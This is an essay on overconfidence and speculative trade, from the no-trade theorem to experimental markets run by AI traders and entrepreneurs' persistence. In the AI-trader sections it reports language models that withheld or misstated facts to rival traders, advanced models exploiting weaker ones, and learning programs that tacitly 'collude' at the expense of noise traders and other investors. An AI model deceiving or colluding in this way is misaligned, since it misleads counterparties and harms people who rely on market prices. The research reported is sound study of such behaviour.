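Now suppose each trader is overprecise, believing their own signal to be 80% accurate but correctly putting the other's at 70%. Erin thinks her signal gives odds of 4 to 1 that the asset is worth 100, and Frank's gives odds of 7 to 3 that it is worth 0. The combined odds are 12 to 7 in favour of 100, so she values the asset at about 63. Frank values it at about 37. They trade even though each knows the other's signal. At a price of 50, each expects to gain about 13 and would pay a fee of up to that amount. But the asset is worth 50 on average whenever the signals conflict,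 so each pays the fee and takes a risk with no expected gain from the trade.

### Agreement and common knowledge

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have a common prior and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. Two people have a common prior if they assign the same probabilities before either receives private evidence. A fact is common knowledge between them if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

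To find out what is common knowledge between two people, one can list situations, starting with the actual one. Next come all the situations that either person cannot tell apart from it, then all those that either cannot tell apart from these, and so on until there is nothing left to add. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every situation on the list. Aumann's proof can use this list. Suppose it is common knowledge that Erin puts the chance of rain at 70% and Frank puts it at 30%. Erin gives her figure in every situation on the list, so the chance of rain across the whole list is 70%. By the same reasoning, Frank's figure makes it 30%. With a common prior, it cannot be both.

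Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied this idea to a trader who receives a private report on the grain crop halfway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate on it. Their no-trade theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Before the private information arrives, the traders have already made every exchange that would benefit them all.
- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
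- The traders agree on how to interpret evidence, meaning how likely each signal would be if the asset were worth 0 and if it were worth 100. They may still disagree about how likely each value is.
- When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everyone is willing to make it.

Under these assumptions, private information cannot lead to a trade that even one trader expects to benefit from. If it did, the traders could have agreed beforehand to make that trade if those circumstances arose. That agreement would have been a beneficial exchange they had missed, which contradicts the first assumption. If all the traders strictly dislike risk, they do not trade at all. The economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who refused to join any club that would accept him as a member.

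*Learning and Belief Based Trade* mentions similar results by Kreps (1977) and Tirole (1982) for traders who don't mind risk. The theorem doesn't apply to overconfident traders because they violate its third assumption. When Erin and Frank are overconfident, they know the same two signals but disagree about how often each one misleads.

### How a bet unravels

Traders can also fail to reach the no-trade outcome because they don't reason far enough. Milgrom and Stokey give an example in which two traders, here called Erin and Frank, bet a dollar on whether an event will happen, with Erin betting that it will. The chance of the event depends on which of five conditions holds.

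| Condition | How likely it is | Chance that Erin wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Erin recognises condition 5 but can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Frank recognises condition 1 but can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose condition 3 holds. Erin knows it is 3 or 4, and Frank knows it is 2 or 3, so on their own evidence each has a two-thirds chance of winning. If each considers only that evidence, they bet.

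Erin and Frank also bet if each thinks one step further. Erin works out that Frank would accept on his own evidence in both condition 3 and condition 4. She concludes that she can learn nothing from his acceptance, and she still accepts. Frank reasons the same way.

If Erin and Frank think it through completely, they never bet. In condition 1, Frank knows that he will probably lose, so he refuses. When Erin can't tell 1 from 2, she therefore knows that Frank will accept only in condition 2, where she usually loses, so she refuses too. Erin also refuses in condition 5, so when Frank can't tell 4 from 5, he knows that she will accept only in condition 4, where he usually loses, and he refuses. Then, when Erin can't tell 3 from 4, she knows that Frank will accept only in condition 3, where the odds are even, and the slightest dislike of risk makes her refuse.

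If Erin stops after one step of reasoning, her mistake is to assume that Frank would accept in condition 4, although he too can think one step ahead and would refuse. She expects to win two times out of three, but the bet goes ahead only when her chance is one in two. So bounded rationality can produce a false probability even though she doesn't overrate her evidence, and someone who saw only the bets couldn't distinguish it from overprecision.

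### The trade that remains

The no-trade theorem concerns purely speculative trade, where the only motive is to profit from private information. A farmer who fears grain prices will fall and a baker who fears they will rise both gain by fixing a price now. A retired person sells shares to cover living expenses, and a younger one buys them to save. Someone more willing to bear risk can take it on from someone less willing. Such trades benefit both sides even if nobody is overconfident, and new needs to trade keep arising. Milgrom and Stokey note that bets on signals can also be attractive when people have no direct way to insure against what worries them.

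Information can create a reason to trade if an asset's owner can act on it. Bond and Eraslan (2006) study assets whose payoff depends on what the eventual owner does, such as a controlling stake in a company. If a buyer knows how to run the company better than the seller does, the stake may actually be worth more if she owns it.

Prices can also move when nobody trades. If Erin and Frank are calibrated and both receive good news, both can come to value the asset at about 84, and its price can rise to that level without either of them selling. Milgrom and Stokey proved that markets of this kind always have an equilibrium in which the change in prices reveals all the traders' combined information. A lack of speculative trade therefore does not by itself mean that information was wasted.

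### A different meaning of "trade"

*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) asks whether AI agents with limited computing power would trade even if they had no private information. Each of the paper's two agents commits in advance to a fixed-length cycle of moves, repeated forever. An agent with more computing power has a longer cycle. In the main example, Matching Pennies, both players show heads or tails in each round, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ.

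Suppose the first player, who wants a match, repeats heads-tails and the second repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, every move in one cycle meets every move in the other exactly once, and each player wins half the time. The first player could win two-thirds of the rounds by always showing tails, a gain of one sixth. With longer cycles of slightly different lengths, the players can make the possible gain from switching as small as they like. If the cycles have the same length, though, each move in one always meets the same move in the other. A player who wins no more than half the rounds could then switch to a sequence that wins all of them, so the possible gain never falls below one half.

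A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Li and Deng proved that two agents whose power always differs slightly can reach one in every finite two-player game, in the limit as their power grows, but that this does not hold if their power is exactly equal. If agents may use shorter cycles than they are capable of, they cannot reach an equilibrium in Matching Pennies at any level of power.

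Li and Deng call the failure to reach equilibrium "trade" because they interpret it as continual strategic adjustment. But the agents exchange nothing in the game, there is no price, and they can't adjust because they committed to their sequences in advance. In ordinary markets, people can trade in equilibrium. The farmer and the baker do, and so do overconfident Erin and Frank, who each do the best they can given their beliefs.

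The failure also depends on the agents being unable to randomise. If each could choose its sequence by secretly tossing a coin for every step, neither could expect to win more than half the rounds by switching, and the game would have an equilibrium. Li and Deng warn that a computational arms race between slightly unequal AI agents could halt trading in markets. Their theorem doesn't support this, because it has no bearing on whether agents with different needs would stop trading. No agent in their model overestimates a probability, so the model is about bounded rationality, not overconfidence.

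### Who pays for research

A price that reveals everything creates a different problem when information is costly. Nobody would pay for a signal they could read from the price for free. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information, and a signal would be worth buying again. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices can reflect costly information only in part, so that those who gather it earn something in return. They called this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

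The money has to come from someone, and in many models it comes from noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to information about the asset's value. Dow and Gorton (2006), in *Noise Traders*, describe their existence as a theoretical hypothesis. Suppose that competition forces a dealer in the asset from the example above to just break even. Of every 100 orders, 20 come from informed traders whose signals are 70% accurate, and 80 come from noise traders, who are equally likely to buy or sell. If the asset is worth 100, 54% of all orders are to buy, and if it is worth 0, 46% are. The dealer therefore sells at 54 and buys at 46.

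An informed buyer pays 54 for an asset worth 70 on average and gains 16. A noise trader who buys at 54 gets an asset worth 50 on average and loses 4. The 20 informed traders gain 320 in total, which is what the 80 noise traders lose.

If a signal costs 10, more people pay for one, until informed traders place half of all orders. The dealer then sells at 60 and buys at 40. Informed traders gain just enough to cover the cost of their signals, and the noise traders' losses pay for all the research. The price moves half as far as each informed trader's signal would justify. Without noise traders, the dealer would sell at 70 and nobody could recover the cost of a signal.

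Noise traders need not believe anything false. A family that sells shares to pay for university may know that the price is slightly unfavourable and sell anyway. Someone who wants an accurate price can also pay for it openly, for example by subsidising a market maker (a dealer) to trade at a loss.

Overconfident traders can also pay for the research. Suppose there are no noise traders, and every trader thinks his signal is 80% accurate when it is only 70% accurate. The dealer knows the true figure and sells at 70. A trader with good news thinks the asset is worth 80 and expects to gain 10, so he will pay up to 10 for the signal. He actually gains nothing from the trade and loses what he paid for the signal. But his order moves the price to 70, and everyone else can see that price. He is the market counterpart of the entrepreneur who reveals information by ignoring the herd, and this is probably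 the best case for overconfident speculation. It benefits people as a whole if an accurate price is worth more to them than the traders spend on signals.

### Effects on volume, prices and welfare

Odean (1998), in *Volume, Volatility, Price and Profit When All Traders Are Above Average*, analysed markets in which the overconfident people are traders too small to influence the price, an insider who takes his own influence into account, or a market maker. He also considered markets where information is costly. In every case, overconfidence increased trading volume and market depth (the amount that people can trade without moving the price much) and lowered the expected utility of the overconfident people. Its effect on the accuracy and volatility of prices depended on who was overconfident.

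*Behavioral Issues* (Gervais, 2019), a set of lecture slides, contains a simplified version with two traders. Each receives a signal equal to the asset's true value plus a random error, and each thinks his own signal is more precise than it is. If they are equally overconfident, the number of shares they exchange depends only on the difference between the errors in their signals, so the volume carries no information about the asset. Calibrated traders in this model would not trade at all. Before fees, each overconfident trader breaks even on average but ends up holding more or less of a risky asset than is sensible.

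Suppose the errors in the signals have the same variance as the asset's value, and each trader believes the variance of his own signal's error is half what it really is. Gervais's formulas then imply that this overconfidence raises the variance of the price by 27%, but raises the average squared gap between price and value, Odean's measure of accuracy, by only 3%. The price moves too far in the direction of the signals and tends to move back later.

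Gervais argues that such a price is no less informative, because its correlation with the asset's value is the same with or without overconfidence (0.816 in this example). In Erin and Frank's market, if both receive good news, their overconfidence pushes the price to about 90 when it should be 84. Anyone who knows how overconfident they are can read 90 as 84.

This correction is incomplete if only one trader is overconfident. With the same figures, his signal has a weight of 3/7 in the price and the calibrated trader's has 2/7, when each should have 1/3. The market underreacts to the calibrated trader's information, as Odean also describes. The correlation between price and value falls to 0.811, and rescaling the price cannot restore it. This loss is tiny, but it would grow with the difference in confidence.

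The effect on volatility can reverse when traders look further ahead. Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang (2023), in *Beliefs Aggregation and Return Predictability*, model competitive traders who disagree about the precision of their information and also try to profit from disagreements they foresee. This short-term speculation makes prices fluctuate less and produces momentum, the tendency of price changes to continue.

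Gervais also lists evidence that trading harms overconfident investors. Barber and Odean found that individual investors traded shares even though their returns after fees were poor, and that men traded more than women and did worse because of the fees. One would expect such results from overconfidence, but people may also trade for fun.

Whether overconfident trade lowers welfare depends partly on whose probabilities one uses. Erin and Frank each expect to gain 13 from their sale, but neither gains anything by the true odds. *Choosing to Disagree in Financial Markets* describes a model in which welfare can be higher when traders choose how to interpret information than when they have rational expectations. However, the true odds are the ones to use when judging what traders will actually have to live on.

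### Overconfidence as a commitment

An overconfident trader can still earn more than a calibrated one if his rivals know he will trade aggressively. Suppose two investment funds have both discovered that an asset is worth 12 more than its current price, and each unit that either fund buys raises the price of all units by 1. If both managers are calibrated, each buys 4 units. The price rises by 8, so each fund earns 4 on each of its 4 units, or 16 in total.

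An overconfident manager thinks the asset is worth 15 more than its price. If his calibrated rival knows this, the rival buys only 3 units to avoid pushing the price up further, and the overconfident manager buys 6. The table shows what a fund earns with each kind of manager.

| Fund's own manager | Calibrated rival | Overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 16 | 9 |
| Overconfident | 18 | 10 |

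Each fund does better with an overconfident manager whatever the other does, but if both hire one, each earns 10 when it could have earned 16. Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, found the same pattern in a fuller model. For some values of its parameters, both funds hire overconfident managers and face a prisoner's dilemma, so overconfidence can persist in the market. In Odean's markets, overconfidence never benefits the overconfident trader, but his insider has no informed rival who would trade less in response.

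The advantage depends on the rival's response. If the rival doesn't know that the manager is overconfident and still buys 4 units, a manager who expects this buys 5.5 and earns only 13.75, less than he would earn if he were calibrated. Bruhin and colleagues looked for a similar response from teammates in their teamwork experiment and did not find one.

In this example the public gains from the funds' loss. With two overconfident managers, the price rises by 10 of the 12 units between it and the asset's value. With two calibrated managers, it rises by only 8. The people who sell to the funds lose 20 in total when the managers are overconfident and 32 when they are calibrated. But if research costs each fund 12, the overconfident funds don't earn enough to cover it. They carry on only because each thinks it is about to earn 25. A fund could commit a calibrated manager to buying just as aggressively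 by paying him a bonus of 3 per unit bought, provided that the rival knows about the bonus.

### Human traders in the laboratory

In *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, Wang, Friedman and Bowen measured these effects in a market with human participants. The asset paid 300 in one state of the world and 100 in the other. Participants drew coloured balls as private signals, each either 60% or 80% accurate, stated how likely each state was, and then had three minutes to trade. They counted as overconfident if their stated probability was further from 50% than the evidence justified.

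The effects of overconfidence depended on what traders knew about one another's information. In some markets where they knew how accurate the signals were across the whole group, more overconfident groups produced more accurate prices, and overconfident experienced traders earned more. In the most realistic version, where traders knew how accurate their own signals were but not how accuracy varied across the group, overconfidence did not improve prices, and it reduced experienced traders' profits.

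The markets generally underreacted to the information that traders held between them. This may explain why overconfidence sometimes helped, since traders who push the price too far can offset the underreaction. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that more overconfident people made more trades, contrary to what Odean's model would suggest. They also found no systematic effect of a few rounds of trading on participants' overconfidence.

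## Experimental markets run by AI traders

If traders bet against one another only because they overrate their evidence, or fail to work out what a willing partner must know, better reasoners should trade less. An experimenter could test this in markets where every speculator is an AI system, by replacing weak models with stronger ones and keeping everything else the same. But if good reasoners refuse to trade with one another, the experimenter learns little about how well they interpret others' trades. One solution is to pay them to trade.

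### A sponsor who pays for information

The logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson developed for prediction markets, puts a formula on the other side of every trade. Traders buy and sell Yes shares, which pay £1 if the answer to some question is yes, and No shares, which pay £1 if it is no. They deal only with an automated market maker, and a sponsor covers its losses. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), Galanis set the price of a Yes share at

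e^(Y/100) / (e^(Y/100) + e^(N/100)),

where Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No shares outstanding. The price is 0.5 when the two numbers are equal, and it rises with every Yes share that someone buys. A No share costs 1 minus the price of a Yes share.

Suppose Erin, from the previous section, has a signal pointing to yes that is right 70% of the time. The price is 0.5. She buys Yes shares until the price reaches 0.7, because up to that point each share costs less than the 70p it is worth to her. She buys about 85 shares for £51. She makes £34 if the answer is yes and loses £51 if it is no, so on average she gains about £8. If she thinks her signal is 80% accurate, she keeps buying until the price reaches 0.8, and her average gain falls to £5. If she thinks it is 90% accurate, she loses £7 on average. A trader who considers only the current trade does best by moving the price to her honest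 estimate, so the rule is proper in the same sense as the Brier score.

Frank trades next and infers from the price of 0.7 that Erin had good news. If his own news is bad, the two signals cancel out, so he buys No shares until the price is back at 0.5 and expects to gain about £9. If his news is also good, he raises the price to 0.84 and expects to gain about £6. Both traders are calibrated here and still trade, whereas in the previous section they could bet against each other only if they were overconfident. Before any news arrives, Erin can expect to earn £8 and Frank £7.

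The sponsor pays the traders' total profit, which depends only on the first and last prices and the answer. If the answer is yes, the profit is 100 × ln(last price / first price). If the price starts at 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about £69, however many people trade. The sponsor makes money if the last price is further from the truth than the first. To make large trades move the price less, the sponsor can replace each 100 in the formula with 1,000, but its maximum loss then rises to £693.

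The no-trade theorem doesn't rule out these trades, because the sponsor knowingly accepts an expected loss in return for a forecast. The sponsor replaces the noise traders, whose losses pay for research in an ordinary market, so nobody has to trade by mistake.

### Three traders and four puzzles

Galanis had teams of three language models trade in markets of this kind. Each trader started with £1,000. They traded on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million, which depended on three facts, A, B and C, such as whether sales in a certain country would pass 1 million. Each fact was equally likely to be true or false. All the traders knew the rules and who knew which facts, and together they always had enough information to work out the answer. They traded in a fixed order, once, twice or three times each.

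| Market | What each trader knows | The answer is yes if | Facts that were true | Ideal price after each of the first three trades | Median probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are true | All three | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | A and B | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | All three | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
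| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are true | All three | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

In the easy market, the first trader knows that A is true, so the answer is yes unless B and C are both false. This trader therefore moves the price to 0.75. The second trader knows that B is true, infers from the price that A is also true, and moves the price to 1.

The very hard market requires a trader to learn from a trade that doesn't happen. The first trader knows that B and C are true. The answer is yes if A is false and no if A is true, so he sets the price at 0.5. Everyone can now infer that B and C are not both false, because if they were, he would have known that the answer was no. The second trader knows that A and C are true but can't tell whether B is, so he leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been false, he would have inferred that B was true and known the answer, so his inaction reveals that C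 is true. The third trader knows that A and B are true, so she can conclude that all three are and should push the price to 0.

This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see whether others' faces are dirty but can't see their own. When Galanis asked the models about the puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but nothing they wrote while trading suggested that they recognised it.

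Fully rational traders would bring the price to the truth in all four markets. Galanis relies on a theorem by Michael Ostrovsky, which covers every Nash equilibrium but requires the contract to be "separable". A contract fails this condition if the price can get stuck at a level that every trader's own evidence supports while the answer is still uncertain. Suppose a contract pays if two fair coins match, and Erin sees one coin and Frank the other. Each puts the chance at 50% whatever they see, so neither has a reason to move the price from 0.5, although together they know the answer. All four of Galanis's contracts are separable, so when a price doesn't reach the truth, the likely cause is limits in the traders' reasoning.

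In January 2026 he ran 1,772 markets with twelve teams drawn from eight models, most of them small or inexpensive. As the table shows, the typical team solved the easy and medium markets but did no better than a coin toss in the very hard one. People seem to face a similar limit. In the laboratory studies that Galanis cites, most participants reasoned no more than two steps about what others know.

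He measured capability with an index that combines tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding and other skills, on which the models scored between 7 and 46. More capable teams made smaller errors on average, mainly because fewer of their markets ended with almost all the probability on the wrong answer. The median error hardly changed. More capable traders earned more, but traders earned less when their team as a whole was more capable.

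A subsidy doesn't prevent trading errors, even though it makes profitable trading possible without them. Ideal trading would have earned each trader £25 on average, but traders actually lost an average of £46, and only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, made a profit. At least half of the markets ended closer to the truth than they began, and traders as a group made money in those. They lost so much in the others that the sponsor, which should have paid for information, gained about £138 per market on average.

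Galanis also found that neither telling traders to plan ahead nor adding extra rounds made a significant difference to accuracy. The starting price had little effect on average, although it mattered in the worst of the very hard markets. In a further 1,728 markets, he told the traders what had happened in the first wave, including which factors went with higher profits, and they did no better.

Letting traders post comments didn't help either. This is more surprising, because they could have solved any market by sharing what they knew. But Galanis told each trader to maximise its own profit. The traders' private notes were about twice as long as their public comments, and they withheld or misstated their facts more often in the harder markets. They became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible last rounds, even in markets where they knew round 6 was not the last. Sharing evidence may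 be the best substitute for overconfidence in an information cascade, but agents that compete for profit have a reason not to share it.

### A price that stays at 0.5

In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with three leading models of the time, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the truth rose from 69% to 81% on the easy puzzle, 69% to 100% on the medium one and 44% to 51% on the hard one. It did not rise on the very hard puzzle, but the markets failed in a different way.

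| Final price in the very hard market | January, all teams | January, four most capable teams | April, leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the truth | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.5 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| More than 0.9 from the truth | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Anywhere else | 13.4% | 12.5% | 6.9% |

Galanis considers this change harmless for traders but unhelpful to anyone who uses the price to learn the answer. But it can help those users if the alternative is a price close to the wrong answer. Suppose a manager acts only when the price is within 0.1 of 0 or 1. She gains £100 if the price is close to the right answer and loses £100 if it is close to the wrong one. With the January teams she would lose about £12 per market on average, and with the April teams she would gain about £6. When the price is near 0.5, she can wait or look for evidence elsewhere.

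The gain is smaller if the manager has to use every price as a probability. The average squared error in the very hard market fell from 0.44 to 0.29, but always guessing 50% would have scored 0.25, so even the April prices were slightly worse than no market. The manager also can't tell from a price of 0.5 whether the evidence is missing or the traders have failed to combine it. Here they had failed to combine it, and she would have done better to ask them for their facts, provided they had no reason to hide them.

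A trader who leaves the price at 0.5 isn't necessarily miscalibrated, because the chance of a yes is exactly 50% given only the two facts it knows. It misses the evidence in the other traders' behaviour, which is a case of bounded rationality. A trader who pushes the price close to 1 has gone well beyond its evidence. The more capable models thus seem much less overconfident but still limited in their reasoning. This is uncertain because the same facts were true in every very hard market, and a test of calibration would need cases with different answers. Models have also improved a good deal since April, and the best may now solve this puzzle.

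### An asset worth 14

*LLM Trading* (2025), by Henning, Ojha and colleagues, adapts an experiment in which human traders regularly produce bubbles, even though everyone knows what the asset is worth. Its AI traders therefore had nothing to infer from one another. Each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 per period, averaging 0.7. Cash earns 5% interest, so 14 units of cash also bring in 0.7 per period. After 30 periods the experimenters exchange each share for 14 units of cash. A share is therefore worth 14 throughout to anyone who doesn't mind risk.

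In 19 markets with 342 human participants, the price averaged 31 and once reached 102. Henning and colleagues then ran three markets for each of six language models, with 20 copies of the same model in each market. The typical gap between price and value was less than 1 unit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, compared with about 21 for the average human market. It was about 4 for Grok-2, whose markets had a small bubble and a crash, and about 5 for GPT-3.5, where the asset's price rose and never came back down. Gemini 1.5 Pro instead sold the asset for less than it was worth at first.

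They also put four copies of each model into the same market. The price stayed near 14 in two of three runs. In the third, a bubble formed but peaked lower than bubbles in human markets usually do. The models' final wealth varied little in these markets.

Accurate prices are easier to achieve here than in Galanis's puzzles, since a trader only has to compare 0.7 with 5% of the price. But Galanis describes a 2026 experiment by Saxena and colleagues in which some groups of language models settled on the true value and others produced speculative bubbles. The advanced models adapted to the less sophisticated ones and exploited them.

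### Traders who learn to hold back

Overconfident traders push prices too far. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied AI traders whose shared errors have the opposite effect. These traders are simple programs that use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, rather than language models. Each program keeps a table that estimates the value of every possible order in every situation. After each trade, it moves one estimate slightly towards the latest result. Early on it often picks an order at random, and later it almost always picks the one with the highest estimate.

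In the main simulations, two such traders are given an asset's exact value and trade the asset alongside noise traders, a market maker and investors who ignore news. A new asset replaces the old one every period. Dou and colleagues ran each simulation 1,000 times and stopped a run only when neither trader's strategy had changed for a million periods.

The two funds from the previous section show how such traders could each earn more by buying less. With calibrated managers, each fund bought 4 units and earned 16. If each bought only 3, the price would rise less and each would earn 18. But either fund could then earn 20.25 by buying 4.5 units while the other still bought 3, so one would expect this restraint not to last.

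Dou and colleagues' traders learned to trade cautiously, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. When there is little noise and many investors ignore the news, the traders learn to react to the last price. If it moved only moderately towards the asset's value, they keep trading cautiously. If it moved a lot, they trade aggressively, which cuts everyone's profits and so punishes any trader who places a large order. This strategy doesn't depend on a biased estimate, but it works only if the price is clear enough to reveal a large order.

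In noisier markets, the restraint comes from a learning error. Suppose a large order earns 20 on average but varies widely with luck, while a small order reliably earns 10. After bad luck, a program's estimate for the large order may fall below 10. It then stops placing large orders, so it gets no new results to correct the estimate. After good luck, it keeps placing them and the estimate comes back down to 20, so only the pessimistic errors last. Dou and colleagues call the resulting restraint collusion through "artificial stupidity". The agents in Banihashem and colleagues' model give up on a better option in the same way.

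Because both traders make this mistake, each leaves more profit for the other. Almost everyone else is worse off, because prices contain less information and are further from the asset's value, and other people's trades move the price more. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues report that the extra profit from the learning error comes mainly from the noise traders, while the extra profit when the AI traders punish large orders comes mainly from the investors who ignore news.

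More accurate learning would weaken the bias, but the traders as a group have little to gain from it. In the earlier version, Dou and colleagues let the programs choose how quickly to forget old results. The programs could settle on a cruder way of learning, even though any one of them could have earned more by switching alone to a better one. More competition helps in both kinds of market. Less noise reduces the learning error but makes large orders easier to detect and punish.

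Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the traders have no agreement and no intent. This matters for the law, but the behaviour misleads people who rely on the price just as much under any other name. A more serious doubt is whether language models would make the same error. A program that only updates a table can't determine why an order lost money, whereas a language model might identify the loss as bad luck.

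### How much the AI traders traded

A fall in trading is thus weak evidence of better reasoning, since traders may hold back because of an error or to protect their joint profits. An accurate price is also weak evidence that trading has stopped. Henning and colleagues give no figures for trading volume, and the price in their market can stay at 14 without any trade, because when no buyer's offer meets a seller's, the market price is the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price. They do report that trading almost disappeared towards the end of the GPT-3.5 markets, which had the least accurate prices, and this doesn't fit a simple link between good reasoning and low volume.

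Galanis did record trading volume. Because his sponsor pays for information, ideal traders would still exchange about 1,115 shares in an average market, all within the first three rounds. The January teams averaged 1,859 shares, and the April models averaged 1,105. In January, volume also rose from about 1,330 shares in three-round markets to about 2,370 in nine-round markets, although the extra rounds should not have added any trades. In April, it rose from about 800 to about 1,300.

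The April figure appears to support the theory partly by coincidence, so it doesn't by itself show that better reasoners cut out the pointless trades and kept the useful ones. In the very hard market, the April models traded about 690 shares when they should have traded about 1,050, because they often left the price near 0.5. Volume in these markets also depends heavily on how certain the last trader is. It takes about 460 shares to move the price from 0.5 to 0.99, and about 460 more to move it from 0.99 to 0.9999. Among the January teams, the more capable ones tended to trade less, but the difference was not statistically significant once Galanis allowed for similarities between markets with the same team.

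Better reasoners should stop trading only if they also believe that the others reason well. A capable trader who meets a weak one has good reason to trade, as the advanced models did in Saxena and colleagues' experiment. The prediction therefore applies to groups in which everyone reasons well and knows that the others do too. Henning and colleagues' traders didn't know which models they were trading against, and the instructions warned them that others might not always make the best decisions.

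None of these markets could show what happens when traders trust their own signals too much. Galanis's traders know facts with certainty, those of Dou and colleagues know the asset's exact value, and those of Henning and colleagues have no private signals. The Federal Reserve herding study used imperfect signals, but its agents traded at a price set by the experiment's rules rather than with one another.

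An experimenter could come closer by giving language models the signals that Erin and Frank had and letting them trade only with each other, without a sponsor. The experimenter would tell some groups the true accuracy of their signals and tell traders in the other groups that their own signals are more accurate than they really are. If the theory is right, good reasoners in the correctly informed groups should soon stop trading, while those in the misinformed groups should continue. The experimenter could then charge for the signals to see whether only the overconfident groups keep buying them, and whether the market prices in those groups are accurate enough to justify what the traders spend.

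## Entrepreneurs and researchers who persist after bad news

Overconfident traders may pay for research that makes prices more accurate. Overconfident entrepreneurs and scientists may keep looking for something valuable after a calibrated person would have given up. Their persistence can help others by leading to new discoveries, whereas the entrepreneurs in Bernardo and Welch's model help others by revealing evidence they already have.

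*Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) models an economy of people who persist after bad news. It concludes that optimism raises output, because optimists are harder to discourage, and also makes outcomes more unequal.

### When to give up a search

Grace is an engineer who keeps modifying a design. Each version builds on the last, so quality rises and falls at random, and a bad run takes time to undo. She can stop whenever she likes and use her best version so far, even if later ones are worse. But the further the current version falls below her best one, the longer she can expect to pay for work that only gets her back to where she was. In Howes and colleagues' model, an entrepreneur quits when the gap between the current and best versions reaches a certain size.

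That size depends on three numbers. The volatility, σ, measures how much quality typically changes in a year. The search costs c per year. The drift, μ, is the average yearly improvement that the searcher expects. If searchers care only about the value of what they find, the largest setback they tolerate is

d = (σ² / 2μ) × ln(c / (c − μ)),

which approaches σ² / 2c as μ approaches zero. The true drift is zero for everyone. Yet each entrepreneur believes that her own project has a positive drift and that the others, who believe the same about theirs, are mistaken. She overestimates her prospects and, because she judges everyone else's correctly, she also overplaces herself.

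Suppose the volatility is 1, the search costs 0.5 per year, and there is no real drift. Grace is calibrated and stops when her current version is 1 below her best. Henry imagines a drift of 0.25 and stops when his current version is 1.39 below his best. Without drift, the final version is worth 0 on average, the same as the starting design. Grace's best version is always worth exactly 1 more than her final one, so it is worth 1 on average. By the same reasoning, Henry's best is worth 1.39 on average.

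A search lasts d² / σ² years on average, which is 1 year for Grace and 1.92 years for Henry. After costs, Grace gains 0.5 and Henry about 0.43. Henry had expected to find something worth 2 and to gain 0.77.

### How much others must benefit

If nobody else benefits from what Henry finds, his optimism is a waste. Howes and colleagues' model doesn't include benefits to others, so suppose each find is also worth some percentage of its value to other people, such as customers and imitators. Henry finds 0.386 more than Grace and ends up 0.075 poorer, so society comes out ahead only if this spillover is more than 0.075 / 0.386, or about 19% of each find's value.

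| Imagined drift | Setback tolerated, and average find | Years of search | Searcher's net gain | Spillover at which society breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 0.49 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.92 | 0.43 | 19% |
| 0.4 | 2.01 | 4.05 | −0.01 | 51% |
| 0.45 | 2.56 | 6.55 | −0.71 | 78% |

As in the teamwork example in the first section, a small error does the believer very little harm, but the harm grows quickly with the size of the error. Someone who imagines a drift of 0.5, equal to the yearly cost, never stops searching. The best amount of optimism depends on the spillover. At 39%, Henry searches for exactly as long as is best for everyone. At 19%, he does no better for society than Grace, and someone whose tolerance exceeded hers by about half as much as Henry's does would do better than either.

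Grace would also search as long as Henry if she received a prize worth 39% of her find, or a grant covering 28% of her costs. Howes and colleagues compare overconfidence to a private subsidy for persistence. Like the bonus in the teamwork example, an actual subsidy can be limited to projects that benefit others.

Howes and colleagues also assume that entrepreneurs care about their rank. One entrepreneur can rise only if another falls, so the group gains only the better finds from this competition. Competing for rank makes even calibrated entrepreneurs search longer than the finds alone would justify, and overconfidence makes them search longer still. Where people compete for status, the spillover must therefore be more than 19% to justify Henry's optimism.

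### Inequality and entrepreneurship

In the example without rank rewards, half of all calibrated searchers find something worth at least 0.69, and a tenth find something worth at least 2.30. If everyone is as optimistic as Henry, these figures rise to 0.96 and 3.19. Lucky searchers gain much more than typical ones in absolute terms, and the variance of the finds nearly doubles. Howes and colleagues prove that the variance also rises when entrepreneurs care about rank.

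They then compare 46 countries. Where the share of entrepreneurs was one standard deviation above average, the Gini coefficient (a common measure of income inequality) tended to be about 0.6 standard deviations above average. This figure fell to 0.47 when they controlled for population and income per head in the 34 countries with data on both. Among the survey measures they tried, the best predictor of entrepreneurship was the share of people who said they had the ability to start a business. Willingness to take risks barely predicted it.

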